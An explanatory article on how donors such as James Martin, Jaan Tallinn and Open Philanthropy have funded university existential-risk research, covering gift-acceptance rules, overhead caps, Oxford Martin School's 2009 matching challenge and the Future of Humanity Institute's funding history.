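# Philanthropic funding of existential-risk research in universities and how donors shape the field

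## How universities came to depend on donors for existential-risk research

Existential-risk research is the academic study of events that could end human history or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and of ways to make such events less likely. Since 2005 it has had centres at Oxford, Cambridge and several American universities. A few rich donors have paid for most of that work, while governments and research councils have contributed less.

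An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An engineered virus that could kill everyone is a clear example. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. A nuclear war whose smoke ruined harvests on several continents would be a global catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt within a century.

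Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A longtermist with a million dollars to give might prefer research that slightly lowers the chance of extinction to a clinic that is certain to save lives this year, because far more people could live in the future than are alive now. People who aren't longtermists can also worry about extinction, since the death of everyone now alive would be reason enough.

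American law defines existential risk more narrowly. Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in 2022, a risk is existential only if the outcome would be human extinction (quoted in Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). This excludes a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The U.S. Code now requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to send Congress a detailed assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk every ten years.

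Even extinction is hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers replacing "human species" in the definition with intelligent and sentient life on Earth, then finds fault with "on Earth". If people had moved to comparably good settlements on other planets, an empty Earth would not be an existential catastrophe. But if Earth's life ended, the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would not make that any less of one. Such wording matters in practice to donors because the written purpose of a gift determines which work the money may pay for.

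### Why ordinary research funders stayed away

A research council usually asks established scholars in the applicant's field whether a proposal's method is sound, which works badly for a subject that has no established field. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the Oxford institute where he worked, Sandberg (2024) writes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a known track record, a clear target and a clear home discipline, none of which the institute had when it started.

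The lack of an established discipline made the research difficult. One question Sandberg describes is how often natural hazards would be expected to wipe out humanity. Answering it requires fossil evidence, probability theory and an argument about what the survivors of past disasters can observe, and no single panel of reviewers covers all three. There was also no standard method. By Sandberg's account, much of the institute's work consisted of checking whether a topic could be investigated at all.

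Results are just as hard to judge. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff survey the donors and organisations concerned with extreme risks from AI. They point out that extinction would be unique and irreversible, so nobody can learn from earlier successes and failures. If the disaster never comes, it is hard to show that a particular project prevented it. They contrast this with environmental work, where a funder can measure water quality, wildlife diversity or carbon dioxide emissions. The early applicants also had no specialised degrees or credentials to show, because no university offered any.

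Some public money was available. The European Union funded work at Oxford on the ethics of human enhancement between 2006 and 2008, and the European Research Council later gave 2 million euros for a project on decisions under radical uncertainty. Both subjects were related to existential risk but closer to conventional academic research, which fits Sandberg's explanation. But he writes about only one institute and warns that his account is not unbiased. It cannot establish how many proposals on existential risk the research councils rejected, or how few they received.

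### The donors who paid instead

Private donors can fund a subject because they think it is important, without a panel's approval. James Martin, a British computing writer and consultant, paid for a school at Oxford, now called the Oxford Martin School, which provided the Future of Humanity Institute's first funding. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and was among its early funders. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark.

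The fourth is Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, much of it through their foundation, Good Ventures. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good, and to act on the answers. Campos and Schiff call it the main grant-maker for work on extreme AI risk and put its grants in that area at $330 million by 2023. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to InfluenceWatch, a reference site on American non-profits.

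### How a gift reaches a research centre

A university first has to decide what kind of money it is being offered. The University of Oxford's *Donations*, a guide for finance staff, distinguishes gifts from grants and contracts. A gift is voluntary and philanthropic. The university fully owns the money and any work that results from it, and the donor may not keep any control, explicit or implicit. A grant supports specific research studies within stated constraints. A contract requires the university to deliver a defined result and the sponsor to pay for it.

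Stanford University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* explains that classifying support as a gift or a sponsored project affects accounting, overhead charges and reports. The University of California forbids its employees to mischaracterise support to avoid overhead or gift fees. Foundations tend to call everything they award a "grant", so the word in a foundation's announcement does not show how the university will classify the money.

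A gift begins as a proposal, which under the University of Huddersfield's *Donations Policy and Procedure* should state the purpose and source of the money and whether the donor means to restrict its use. The University Secretary then decides what checks to make and whether the gift needs a written agreement, which fixes its purpose. Under the University of Nottingham's *Gift Acceptance Policy* (2020), staff cannot set up a restricted fund without such an agreement, and it should give the donor no influence over appointments, scholarships or other awards.

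When a donor offers a gift, the university decides separately whether to accept it. The University of Nottingham refers gifts of £100,000 or more to a committee of senior staff and volunteers. Under the University of Leicester's *Philanthropic Gift Acceptance Policy*, a gift is accepted only once the university has authorised it, with a signature where its procedures require one.

In 2020, Christ Church, an Oxford college, adopted the university's guidelines on accepting gifts, and its *Ethical Gift Giving Policy* sets out the criteria. Officials ask whether the money might be the proceeds of crime, whether it could limit freedom of enquiry or create a conflict of interest, and whether it would damage the university's reputation. When an anonymous donor gives through an intermediary, two senior officers must know who the donor is and find them acceptable.

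Two further rules in the guidelines matter for a field where a few donors give repeatedly. Once Oxford has approved a donor, it presumes it will approve the donor's next gift unless circumstances have changed. It reconsiders a gift it has already accepted only if it learns something that might have made the gift unacceptable and that it could not reasonably have known at the time.

In *Ethical Principles Behind the Acceptance of Gifts in Europe*, which covers British universities, CASE asks every institution to publish its ethical guidelines. Oxford does so, but the student newspaper Cherwell (2025) still calls its checks opaque because outsiders cannot see how the review committee applies its criteria. Cherwell also notes that the public never learns who gave some very large donations.

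Under the University of Oxford's *Accounting Guidance Notes*, departments must send all philanthropic donations through a central Gift Registry, which runs a separate bank account for them. The registry verifies the source of donations above £20,000. A restricted gift gets its own code, and the department must check that each cost fits the donor's wishes. Where the university manages a gift as a project, it budgets only the sum received, not sums pledged, so that the department cannot spend money it hasn't received. At the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg reports, it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account, even after both the funder and the university had approved it.

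Overhead comes off next. Overhead, or indirect cost, is the expense of buildings, accountants and general administration that no single project can claim. Practice varies a lot:

- Oxford takes a one-time 2.5% of each gift, up to £250,000, under the University of Oxford's Donor Charter of July 2024. A gift of £10 million reaches the ceiling.
- Berkeley takes 10.5% of a research gift and 5% of other gifts. Of the 10.5%, the unit that administers the research keeps 7.5 points, central research offices receive 2, and 1 goes to future research, as UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006) sets out in its 2021 revision.
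- Coefficient Giving sets the limit from the donor's side. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* allows universities at most 10% of direct costs, so a grant of 110 dollars may contain 10 dollars of overhead.

These percentages have different bases. Berkeley's fee leaves 895,000 dollars of a million-dollar research gift for the work, while Coefficient Giving's cap leaves at least about 909,000 dollars of a grant of the same size. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the university cap as non-negotiable, while other organisations can typically charge 15%. The cap is not unusual among foundations. Carnegie Mellon University's *Foundation Relations Administrative Fee Information* lists 10% for the Gates Foundation and 20% for the Ford Foundation.

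Most research money is spent on staff, whom universities hire under their own rules. Oxford promises in its Donor Charter to keep donors informed about a post they have funded, but the university nominates the candidates and runs the selection. A centre's director doesn't fully control appointments either. Sandberg recalls that outside faculty members sat on the institute's appointment panels, and that it was nearly impossible to hire a senior scholar from a discipline other than philosophy. A donor could therefore give money for interdisciplinary work and the institute might still be unable to hire the people to do it.

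The university reports to the donor while the work goes on. The University of Louisville's *Sponsored Project or Gift Designation* says that a gift typically requires only stewardship reports, which tell the donor how the university has used the money, while a sponsored project typically has deliverables, a timetable and a financial report. The last step is renewal. A research gift to Berkeley is irrevocable, so a disappointed donor cannot take it back, but the donor does not have to make another. If the university's priorities change, Oxford promises to discuss other uses of a restricted gift with the donor or a representative.

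### Restricted, endowed and matched money

A restricted gift is money that the university may spend only on a purpose the donor has agreed to. An unrestricted gift, or general support, leaves the choice to the recipient. Oxford's accountants treat money for the general purposes of a whole department as unrestricted, but money for a sub-unit of a department as restricted if the donor has named the sub-unit in writing. They therefore classify a gift to a named research centre as restricted even if the centre can spend it freely. UC Berkeley, by contrast, defines a research gift as "unrestricted funds" for the research of specified faculty members or programmes. A centre's director will care less about these classifications than about whether the donor has tied the money to a topic.

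Endowments and term grants also differ in how long they last. A university invests an endowment and uses the returns to fund work indefinitely, whereas a centre spends a term grant within a fixed number of years. The University of Oxford holds permanent endowments, whose capital it may not spend, and expendable ones, whose capital its trustees may spend at their discretion. Its main endowment fund aims to pay out about 4% of its assets a year. At that rate, a £10 million endowment would yield roughly £400,000 a year, enough for a handful of posts. A five-year grant of the same size would provide £2 million a year until it ended.

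A term grant is therefore better for growing quickly than an endowment, which offers more security. Sandberg concludes from his institute's history that long-term funding with fewer limits on topic is worth more than large grants. Although recipients can be expected to say this, he sensibly points out that building a new field takes longer than most grants last.

With a matching grant, unlike a plain gift, the donor pays only to the extent that other donors give too. If a donor offers to match up to £500,000 pound for pound and the centre raises £300,000 elsewhere, the donor pays £300,000 and keeps the remaining £200,000.

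Matches can also arise without a formal offer. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. If a centre will accept no more than half its income from one funder, each dollar from elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from that funder. If the limit is 40%, each outside dollar lets it accept about 67 cents more (0.4 divided by 0.6).

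### How donors affect research without dictating results

Oxford's definition of a gift rules out donor control after acceptance, but donors can still have a great deal of influence by choosing what to fund and, later, whether to fund it again.

Donors influence research first through the choice of topic. A university can refuse a gift for the study of pandemics, but if it accepts one, it cannot spend the money on asteroids. Other funders also influence what researchers study. Sandberg writes that the Future of Humanity Institute, in its early years, sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. A member complained at the time that the shortage of private, unrestricted money forced the institute to chase academic funds.

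Donors also choose people. University rules keep them out of appointments, but they can pick a scholar and then give to that scholar's work. Oxford's accounting rules provide for gifts to a named member of staff, and Berkeley defines research gifts as gifts for specified people or programmes. Where a field has no credentials, the donor's opinion of a person matters more than usual. Campos and Schiff describe early funders of AI safety who had to back individuals and teams without established signs of credibility.

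Grant-makers cannot observe a catastrophe that did not happen, so they judge a project's success by indirect indicators. Campos and Schiff argue that these indicators often derive from the funder's views about which developments make catastrophe more or less likely. A funder who expects AI to improve gradually has reason to value experiments on present systems, while one who expects a sudden leap may think such experiments nearly worthless. The two could honestly disagree about whether the same project succeeded.

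Some funders also ask about additionality, the part of the research that would not have existed without the gift. If ten other teams are already pursuing a question, an eleventh adds little by this measure, however good its papers are. Researchers who know this have a reason to look for neglected questions.

Funding students shapes a field more slowly, since doctoral students may later become supervisors and reviewers. It is a form of field-building, which is spending meant to create a research community through academic posts, courses, conferences and journals. When a donor endows scholarships at Oxford, the university reserves the right to approve the awards, but a foundation that funds students directly can choose them itself. Coefficient Giving reports that it has offered scholarships and career-transition grants to researchers who went on to start organisations in technical AI safety.

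Finally, donors decide when to stop funding. A donor who gives an endowment largely gives up that power, while one who makes a series of short grants regains it every few years. Donors may stop even if they are satisfied with the research. Coefficient Giving notes that Good Ventures passes over some opportunities that its own staff consider outstanding, and that the range of work Good Ventures will fund has changed over time. Where several centres depend on one funder, such a change can affect all of them at once. Coefficient Giving accepts that much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from it and Good Ventures, and that other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it says it was slow to see that technical safety research had become a better investment, and was glad that a smaller, independent fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime.

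## James Martin's gifts to Oxford and the matching challenge of 2009

In 2005 James Martin endowed a school at Oxford for research on the world's largest problems, and the university decided which topics to fund from the returns. In 2009 he promised more money, but only if other donors gave as much.

### The gift of 2005

Martin studied physics at Keble College, Oxford, in the 1950s, before he made his fortune in computing. *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School* (Garner, 2005) traces the idea of the School to a meeting in Bermuda between Martin and John Hood, who later became Oxford's vice-chancellor. Martin told Garner that an American university would have looked mainly for technological solutions, and he wanted more than that. He had already paid for an Oxford institute on science and civilisation, which became part of the new School.

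Accounts of the gift's size differ. *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) gives it as £60 million, or $100 million. Later accounts put it at over £70 million because the pound had fallen, not because Martin had added to it. In March 2009, Gibbs, writing for the environmental news site edie, converted the $100 million into £71 million. A year later, Philanthropy Impact's *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year* put the gift at £66 million.

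The dollar figure is safer to use, though journalists have reported that incorrectly too. The Independent's *Computer tycoon's $50m bequest secures Oxford research into sciences* puts the gift at £100 million instead of $100 million, which overstates it by about half. The Register (2013) reported that Martin gave $150 million to set up the School, which is evidently the sum of the 2005 endowment and the 2009 matching pledge.

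The endowment was meant to produce about £3 million a year for research in perpetuity, according to The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems*. That is 5% of £60 million. Oxford's main endowment fund now aims to pay out 4%, which would yield £2.4 million on the same capital. The only comparable support the newspaper found at Oxford was £75 million that the Wolfson Foundation had given over 40 years.

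The School had a small permanent hub and a changing set of research institutes, or "spokes". CORDIS's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems* explains that the hub would consist of a director, a few administrators and about ten fellows. Each institute applied with a project outline and clear objectives, and received money for three years. The exception was Martin's earlier institute, which was meant to connect the others. An Oxford press officer told Guinnessy that the School was "a virtual school in a way", since it had no real central base.

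This design let the School drop a subject without closing down. The endowment secured the hub's funding, while the institutes had to win renewal or find other money. Although the grants came from a permanent endowment, three years is very short for building a new field.

Catastrophic risk was part of the School's remit from the start. Its website listed climate change, food shortages, war, influenza epidemics, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions among the dangers its researchers might study. The list also included inequality and population growth, and the first institutes worked on the human mind, ageing and the environment. By March 2009 the School had 15 units. Only the Future of Humanity Institute, which the School had funded since 2005, studied human extinction as a central subject.

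### How the matching challenge worked

On 12 March 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis, Martin pledged up to $50 million to match new gifts to the School. He later said that people had thought he was "nuts" to do it then. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Spring Newsletter* (2009) gives the terms:

- Martin would add one dollar for each dollar from another donor.
- Each outside gift had to be at least $1 million.
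- Donors had one year, until 12 March 2010.
- Half of the "matched funds" would go to the research project and half to the School, for seed funding, new opportunities and public outreach.

The first pledge, of nearly £1 million, was for a programme on the future of cities. By the deadline the School had secured enough outside money to claim Martin's whole pledge. The Oxford Martin School counted 30 donors, including individual philanthropists, charities, corporations and research bodies. Newman (2010), in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*, names two of them, the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft. Ian Goldin, the School's director, reported in the *Summer Newsletter 2010* (James Martin 21st Century School, 2010) that the School had chosen 19 of more than 35 applications.

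The 30 donors gave an average of about $1.7 million each, not far above the minimum. Martin's money brought the total to $100 million, or about $5.3 million for each of the 19 programmes.

That average is probably too high, because part of the money went to the School. Goldin said at the launch that donors would be helping to provide twice what they gave. This was true of the School and the project combined, but the project alone received less than twice the gift. If "matched funds" means only Martin's contribution, a $1 million gift produced $1.5 million for the project and $500,000 for the School. On that reading, the average programme received about $3.9 million.

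The wording could also mean that the School took half of both the gift and the match. A $1 million gift would then have produced $1 million for the project, the same as without a match. Donors would probably have objected to losing half of their own gifts, so the project more likely received $1.50 for each dollar given.

In 2010, the Oxford Martin School announced that Soros and Martin had each pledged $5 million under the matching offer for a five-year programme on economic modelling, led by the Oxford economist David Hendry. Soros's contribution was a tenth of the outside money in the challenge. The programme had $2 million a year if it received all $10 million, or $1.5 million a year if the School kept half of Martin's contribution.

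The year before, Soros had founded the Institute for New Economic Thinking to promote reform of economics, and he gave his $5 million through it. Cherwell's *Billionaire to fund new economics institute at Oxford* reports that he hoped to set up similar centres at other leading universities, including Princeton and Columbia. So he might well have paid for research of this kind without Martin's offer, at Oxford or elsewhere. The match clearly did commit $5 million of Martin's money to a subject that Soros had chosen. This one case cannot show whether matching offers make donors give more in general, which would have to be tested by experiment.

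### The 19 programmes

In its 2010 newsletter, the School marked 15 units as new and listed five projects inside its existing institutes. One of the five, nuclear materials, was also among the 15, so the total is 19. The table sorts them by subject, and the last column gives the years in which the School funded them, according to its 2015 list.

| Subject | Programme | Aim | School funding |
|---|---|---|---|
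| Climate and energy | Geoengineering | Assess deliberate large-scale interventions in the climate, including their ethics and governance | 2010, continuing |
| Climate and energy | Modelling and predicting climate change | Make regional climate forecasts more reliable | 2010–2015 |
| Climate and energy | Tidal power | Generate power from slow tidal flows | 2010–2015 |
| Climate and energy | Solar energy | Develop cheaper and more efficient organic solar cells | 2010–2015 |
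| Climate and energy | Nuclear energy | Solve materials problems that limit nuclear power | 2010, continuing |
| Nature and food | Biodiversity | Turn research on the loss of species into policy | 2009, continuing |
| Nature and food | Plants | Raise crop yields and conserve species | 2010, continuing |
| Health and biology | Vaccine design | Develop vaccines against pandemic influenza, malaria, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and meningitis | 2010, continuing |
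| Health and biology | Healthcare innovation | Find affordable ways to manage chronic disease | 2010, continuing |
| Health and biology | Biodiversity and infectious disease | Study the links between the two | Host institute continuing |
| Health and biology | Stem cells | Recruit fellows and equip a shared laboratory | Host institute continuing |
| Health and biology | Mind and machine | Observe and alter brain activity, and examine the ethics of doing so | 2010, continuing |
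| Economics and population | Economic modelling | Improve forecasts and policy for sudden economic change | See below |
| Economics and population | Global economic development | Explain why some regions have stayed poor | 2010, continuing |
| Economics and population | Future of cities | Study how cities can adapt over 50 years | 2009, continuing |
| Economics and population | Global migration | Build scenarios of future migration | Host institute continuing |
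| Economics and population | Population and environment | Study how demographic and environmental change interact | Host institute continuing |
| Computing and cosmology | Future of computing | Make computing more secure, reliable and energy-efficient | 2010–2014 |
| Computing and cosmology | Computational cosmology | Handle very large sets of data | 2010, continuing |

None of the 19 took human extinction as its subject. Four dealt directly with dangers that could do serious harm worldwide. Their subjects were vaccine design, biodiversity and infectious disease, climate modelling, and geoengineering. Only one of the vaccine researchers' five targets was explicitly pandemic. A broader count could reach seven by adding those on plants, biodiversity and economic modelling, because failed harvests, ecological collapse and financial crashes can also cause worldwide harm. The researchers in solar,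 tidal and nuclear power worked on devices and materials that could reduce the danger from climate change, but they did not study the danger itself.

Four out of 19 is a small share given what Martin said he wanted. In 2005 he spoke of problems that "could threaten the future of humanity itself". When he launched the challenge, he hoped to attract people who were worried about global warming, civilisation and the "singularity", a point at which humans could no longer control technological change.

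The rules of the challenge partly explain the result. A topic could receive matched money only if an Oxford academic proposed it, an outside donor gave a large sum, and the School approved it.

Each of these conditions favoured established subjects. All 15 units the School marked as new had at least one professor among their directors. Oxford had professors of botany, engineering and economics who could prepare a proposal quickly, whereas existential risk had no department and few senior scholars. The $1 million minimum ruled out topics that had only small donors, however many. An academic could look for a donor to support an existing plan, but a donor such as Soros could also arrive with an agenda and find academics who shared it.

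The School still had a real choice, since it turned down almost half of the applications. Goldin wrote that the 19 winners best met its criteria. But it chose among proposals that academics had made and that depended on outside money. The list of winners doesn't show whether a proposal on human extinction failed for lack of a donor, lost to a stronger application, or was never written.

Martin gave up a good deal of control by making this offer. The School could use the endowment to fund a neglected subject even if no other donor cared about it. The matching money roughly doubled the School's size, but apart from the School's own share, it could not go to a subject that no other donor cared about.

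### What happened to the programmes and the School

The School dropped "21st Century" from its name in the summer of 2010, adopting the short name Oxford Martin School, and relaunched that September with 30 programmes. Goldin's staff explained in the Oxford Martin School's *Newsletter* (2010) that they wanted to strengthen the School's connection with the university.

Five years later, many of the new programmes were still going. *Ideas into Action*, the Oxford Martin School's report on its first ten years, gives the dates of School funding for each one. Support for computing had ended in 2014, and for solar energy, tidal power and climate modelling in 2015. Ten of the other new units still had School funding, as did the four institutes that housed matched projects, though the institutes' funding dates do not show when those projects finished. The School no longer listed an Institute for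 Economic Modelling. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, listed from 2012, seems to have replaced it.

Research sometimes continued after School funding ended. Goldin described the School as a "kickstarter" and wrote that many of its programmes had become independently funded institutes. But the School guaranteed nothing to programmes that could not find other money.

Outside donors also seem to have affected which of the School's older units lasted. Of the 15 units in March 2009, eight had lost the School's funding by 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute was one of the eight, although its director ran a separate School programme on future technology from 2011. The other seven had all benefited from the challenge. Five each had their own matched project, and the other two, the former James Martin Institute and the Environmental Change Institute, together led the programme on cities.

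Part of that pattern may be bookkeeping, since the School probably counted the matched money as its own funding. The units that attracted donors may also have been stronger to begin with. But the endowment clearly did not guarantee any particular subject a permanent place, and finding an outside donor was at least a good sign that a unit would survive.

Research results are harder to credit to the match. Members of the vaccine programme belonged to the collaboration that developed Bexsero, a meningitis B vaccine that British children began to receive routinely in September 2015. The programme had started only five years earlier, so the vaccine must owe much to earlier work that others funded. The programme's researchers were also running clinical trials of vaccines meant to protect against all types of influenza, work that is closer to the study of catastrophic risk.

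The School reported that it had raised and invested £50 million in research programmes between 2005 and 2015, and that this had helped researchers obtain "a further £184m". It also called this 268% leverage, but a further £184 million would be 368% of £50 million. If £184 million was the total, including the School's £50 million, the outside money came to £134 million, which is 268%. Goldin's statement that other funders had "more than tripled" the available resources fits £134 million better.

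It is also unclear how the School counted the money from the challenge. The $100 million was worth about £65 million in 2010, more than the £50 million that the School says it put into programmes over the decade. The School may have counted some donors' gifts as outside funding, kept part of the money for later years, or spent part of it on the hub. Good researchers might also have won some of the £134 million in outside funding without the School's help.

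Martin died in 2013. That October the School moved into the renovated Old Indian Institute in the centre of Oxford, so it was no longer a virtual school. A committee of senior university officials controlled its research funding. Martin's widow, Lillian, sat on a separate council that advised and supported the School.

In 2015 the School began holding competitions on themes it chose. The first concerned resources and dangers that countries share, and the School funded projects on oceans, energy systems, and pandemics and antibiotic resistance. The competitions let the School choose a risk and then look for academics to study it, whereas during the matching challenge it had to wait for a proposal and a donor.

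The Oxford Martin School's *20 Years of Impact* (2025) reports that the School had supported more than 100 programmes by October 2025 and launched four more that month. The School had also helped to pay for work on AI governance, the tracking of COVID-19 variants, and Our World in Data, a website of research and statistics on global problems. The School's *About Us* reports more than 30 current programmes, so about two-thirds of those it has supported have finished or moved to other funding.

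To qualify now, research must be of the highest academic quality, tackle a problem of global significance, and be impossible without the School's support. The last condition, a test of additionality, is difficult to apply when an outside donor is already willing to pay, but the School still looks for such donors. Oxford University's *Philanthropy Report 2021/22* describes a gift from the Login5 Foundation that paid for research on digital tools that could reduce the environmental damage from farming.

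## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with a small part of James Martin's gift to Oxford. The money was enough to employ a few people for three years, but the institute lasted 19. During its first decade it relied on money from the university, public funders, companies and private donors, and its staff often had to fit their research to what each funder would pay for. From 2017 one foundation provided most of the new money and gave them much more freedom. The institute grew to about 40 staff before the faculty that housed it stopped it from hiring.

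### The first funders

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when he heard that Martin planned to pay for research on the future. He made his case to the university's development office, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter that draws heavily on interviews with former staff. Staff liked to tell of a dinner at which Bostrom won Martin over, but Bostrom told Ough that there had been no single turning point.

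The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, although many of the people it wanted to hire were not philosophers. Members of the faculty interviewed Sandberg, who had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, before he joined in January 2006.

Sandberg lists the main sums for the period up to 2016:

- The Martin School gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 for a programme on future technology.
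- Amlin, a reinsurance company, gave £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016.
- Private donors gave £760,000 before 2016.

He puts the shares at 60% for the School, 20% for Amlin and 20% for private donors. The sums come to about £4.2 million, or less than £400,000 a year. In the early years this paid for only three salaried researchers besides the director.

Sandberg's percentages leave out grants the institute won from public bodies and in open competition. The European Union paid for its first major project. In 2015 its researchers won $1.8 million in the competition made possible by Elon Musk's gift, and the European Research Council awarded the institute 2 million euros. At roughly $1.50 and 1.35 euros to the pound, these two grants were worth about £2.7 million together. Counting them as income in the first period lowers the School's share from 60% to about 36%. But they arrived near the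 end of that period, so 60% better reflects the institute's funding in the years when Bostrom and his colleagues were choosing their subjects.

### Enhancement, insurance and jobs

The European project ENHANCE (2006 to 2008) dealt with human enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or genetic changes to improve ordinary human abilities. The institute and a neighbouring Oxford centre for practical ethics studied the enhancement of memory and thinking. Sandberg recalls that he and his colleagues tried to deliver what the grant required while protecting time for the questions that really interested them.

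Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to promote radical improvements to human biology, and Sandberg belonged to the same circles, so the EU had not imposed the subject of enhancement on them. They would probably have written about it anyway, though perhaps less. By about 2010 they had decided that enhancement was likely to matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI, and the institute wound down most of the work.

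The institute's researchers also pursued other interests during the project. They held a workshop in 2007 on copying a human brain into a computer and organised a conference in 2008 on global catastrophic risk. Bostrom co-edited a book on the subject that year, with chapters on dangers such as asteroids and nuclear war. The institute's publications included 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, though Sandberg admits that the staff may have written a fair amount of this work to satisfy grants.

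Staff complained that they took on less relevant work to pay the bills, and one member worried that this work would discourage private donors by making the institute look unfocused. The institute would then need even more academic grants, and its research would become even more scattered. Unrestricted gifts could break that cycle, but before 2016 private gifts were too small to do so.

Amlin brought a problem from its own business, reinsurance. Reinsurers sell insurance to insurance companies, which need it because one hurricane or earthquake can produce more claims than they can pay. The industry relies on mathematical models of such catastrophes, and many firms use the same leading ones. If a popular model understates the danger of a particular storm, every firm that uses it may charge too little and hold too little capital for that storm. Seemingly independent firms could then fail together,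 much as banks did in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

Over three years the researchers studied how shared models create hidden correlations between companies, and how insurers could use a wider variety of models. They also studied biased error-checking, in which a modeller rechecks surprising results but accepts expected ones, and so tends to remove only the errors that contradict expectations. In 2015 the collaboration produced a scoring system for systemic risk.

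Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Amlin's funding obliged the institute to study insurance, although Sandberg found the subject fascinating. Sandberg calls this research useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute later passed it to a collaboration with the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford.

The work was closely related to the institute's main subject. In 2010 Sandberg had written a paper with his colleagues Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand about estimates of very small risks. Suppose a physicist calculates that a new particle accelerator has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is wrong, the true risk depends mostly on how likely disaster is in that case. Amlin wanted to know what happens when a whole industry trusts calculations that may contain such errors.

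The Martin School gave its money for a much broader purpose. Under Ian Goldin, the School asked its researchers to explain how their findings could change the world and supported their efforts to reach policymakers. The future technology programme's task was to study long-range technological change and its effects on society.

The institute's best-known result was about automation, not extinction. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne found a new way to analyse which jobs machines might take over, and estimated that 47% of jobs could be at risk. Sandberg calls this claim widely cited and widely misunderstood. The figure is an estimate of the share of jobs at risk, not a forecast of how many people will lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne's line of research later got its own programmes at the School.

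The philosopher Vincent Müller also came in through the technology programme, and Sandberg gives him much of the credit for the institute's AI conferences. The institute hired its first two technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. Bostrom had been writing a general book on existential risk since 2009, but its chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest. He published it in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the danger of machines that far surpass human intelligence. The School's brief was broad enough to cover work on AI, whereas Amlin's money was for research on insurance.

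### What Open Philanthropy paid for, and why

After the success of *Superintelligence*, the institute found it much easier to raise money. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to the institute, totaling $20.4 million.

| Date | Purpose | Sum awarded |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | A specialist in biosecurity | $115,652 |
| March 2017 | General support | £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) |
| July 2018 | AI, biosecurity, long-term strategy and training | Up to £13,428,434, with $12,250,810 committed |
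| February 2020 | Doctoral posts | $939,263 |
| May 2020 | Research Scholars Programme | £1,298,023 ($1,586,224) |
| 2021 | Programmes for early-career researchers | $3,121,861 |
| November 2021 | Administration and operations | $400,000 |
| Not dated | A survey of economists | $30,000 |

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) explains the case for its general support grant. The institute was then spending about £1 million a year, and most of its income came from academic grants that were irregular and hard to predict. It planned to add £1 million of the new money to its reserves, which held only £327,000, and to hire junior staff with the rest. With more than a year's spending in reserve, it could offer someone a job without waiting for a grant decision, or keep a researcher on between grants.

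Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly because of Bostrom. It considered *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis so far of the risks of advanced AI, and hoped the money would help him write more. It also liked the breadth of the other researchers, their sympathy with effective altruism, and their technical work with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI.

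Open Philanthropy also had doubts. Junior researchers seemed to get little supervision. Bostrom did much of the institute's most important work and already had funding, so extra money might produce much less than a proportional gain. The institute also had little experience of policy work and limited expertise in machine learning and biotechnology. The first two doubts concerned how Bostrom ran the institute. Open Philanthropy described his limited attention to junior staff as a deliberate choice that was not necessarily unreasonable, and it gave more than six times as much the following year.

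Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 and 2018 grants for Open Philanthropy, had co-written the institute's 2014 report on insurance modelling with Sandberg and another colleague. His familiarity with the institute probably helped him see its weaknesses, though a reader might reasonably want a more distant judge for a grant of this size. The institute's staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's accounts of both grants before publication.

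In 2018 Open Philanthropy offered up to £13.4 million over three years, about £4.5 million a year. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the largest parts were for a training programme led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity research, and research on AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should manage AI. Sandberg and an earlier account of the award by Good Ventures both give the sum as £13.3 million, slightly below the final figure.

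Both figures are maximums. By the last recorded revision, in January 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million, and the rest depended on successful hiring. Open Philanthropy did not state an exchange rate, but at $1.30 to the pound the commitment was worth about £9.4 million, or 70% of the maximum.

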